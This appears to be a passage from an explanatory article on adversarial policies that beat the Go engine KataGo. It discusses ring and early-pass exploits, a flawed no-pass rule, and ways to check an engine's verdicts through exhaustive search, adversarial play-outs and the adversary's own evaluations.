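The algorithm can also prove who wins, but usually only near the end of a game. With the 6.5-point bonus for White that Wang and colleagues used, Black needs 184 of the board's 361 points and White needs 178. Once one side's unconditional groups and territory reach the required total, the result is certain.

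A rule based on a valid proof can still cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its unconditional territory. This blocked the exploit that got KataGo to pass too soon, but it created a new weakness in seki, positions where opposing groups share liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. In one seki, KataGo without the rule passed and won by 8.5 points. With the rule, it had to play in the seki and would lose by 25.5. The algorithm had correctly identified which groups were alive, but the rule rested on a false assumption that passing was unsafe while any legal move remained outside that territory.

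Exhaustive search gives another kind of proof. Erik van der Werf solved the five-by-five board by computer in 2002, showing that Black can take every point by starting in the centre. Later exact solutions covered rectangular boards of up to 30 points. A full-size board, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is far too large to solve this way.

Small solved boards are good for testing the accuracy of an engine's evaluations, but they cannot test for this weakness. A ring around nine points, like the nine-by-nine example near the beginning, would fill the edge of a five-by-five board and leave no room for attackers outside. The cyclic adversary needs a board of at least twelve by twelve. Two engines could match the exact solution on every five-by-five position and still both misjudge a large ring.

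An exhaustive search of one part of a full board would be more relevant. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that KataGo lost while using 10 million visits, and found an average of 8.4 moves between its last chance of winning and the capture. With so few moves, such a search, limited to the ring and the stones around it, might sometimes settle the race. But someone would have to decide where the relevant area ends, and a threat elsewhere on the board can change the result.

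### Playing the position out against an adversary

Playing out a position can also test a judgment about who is winning. Someone could set up the disputed position, give the side judged to be losing to a trained adversary, and have the engine play the other side. Ju and colleagues did much the same with their own networks and 24 positions that contained rings.

If the adversary wins, people can check the game record for evidence such as the capture of a large ring. The record does not settle whether the engine's original verdict was wrong, because the engine may have had a winning position and lost it through a later mistake. A strong player can look for the last move that would have saved the game, as the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team did for ten of KataGo's losses at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of the ten positions. Longer search by the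 same engine can therefore expose some mistakes that a second engine might share. However, it failed on all five positions from a stronger version of the adversary, even at a billion visits.

If an engine wins every game, that is evidence only about the adversary it faced. The May 2023 KataGo network, which had trained on ring positions, won all 50 of its games against the original adversary at just 32 visits a move. The exact binomial interval puts that adversary's true win rate below about 7 per cent, but it reached 47 per cent after a further 1,155 GPU-days of training.

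An adversary may also fail because the starting position has no ring for it to attack. Failure is most informative when the position already contains the suspected danger and the adversary has trained extensively against that engine, though even then it can miss a different weakness.

### A second opinion from the adversary

The adversary's network can also give a second evaluation of a position without playing the game out, because it learned from games that KataGo lost. The clearest measurements come from the earlier adversary that won by getting KataGo to pass too soon.

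Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between their adversary and KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move on the board, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent in every game, but its actual win rate was 1.2 per cent. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when it was about to lose by 86.

The adversary estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, and the true figure was 98.8. Shortly before the end of the game, its predictions had a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo. Judging by their size, these are errors in the predicted score, in which case the adversary was typically off by about 2 points and KataGo by about 223. Training this adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent of the estimate for KataGo. Wang and colleagues conclude that neural networks can predict these results well, and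 suspect that KataGo failed because such games were so unlike the ones it had played against itself in training.

A second opinion like this can be valuable even if it is often wrong on ordinary positions. One engine in the worked example errs on 5 per cent of all positions, whether hard or not. When A agrees with that engine, the verdict is wrong 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 0.08 per cent when A agrees with a second engine of its own kind. On hard positions, an agreed verdict is wrong 32 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent, which is a great improvement but still far too often for agreement to certify the judgment.

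There would also be many more false alarms, since A is wrong in only one of every 29 disagreements with the weaker engine.

The adversary is also limited as a judge because it predicts who will win its game against KataGo, not who would win with best play. KataGo won all 1,600 test games against this adversary when a rule prevented it from passing early, so it probably had a winning position in many of the games it passed and lost. The adversary was right that KataGo would lose those games, but its estimates could easily have misled a player who took them as judgments of the position. It also trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, so its estimates for other positions are less trustworthy.

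There is less evidence about ring positions. Wang and colleagues report that the cyclic adversary's estimates change more slowly than KataGo's and are less confident. In a randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. They give no accuracy figures for the cyclic adversary comparable to those for the earlier adversary. Running the cyclic adversary's network on ring positions that people have already solved would show whether it evaluates them correctly or has only learned to predict KataGo's mistakes.
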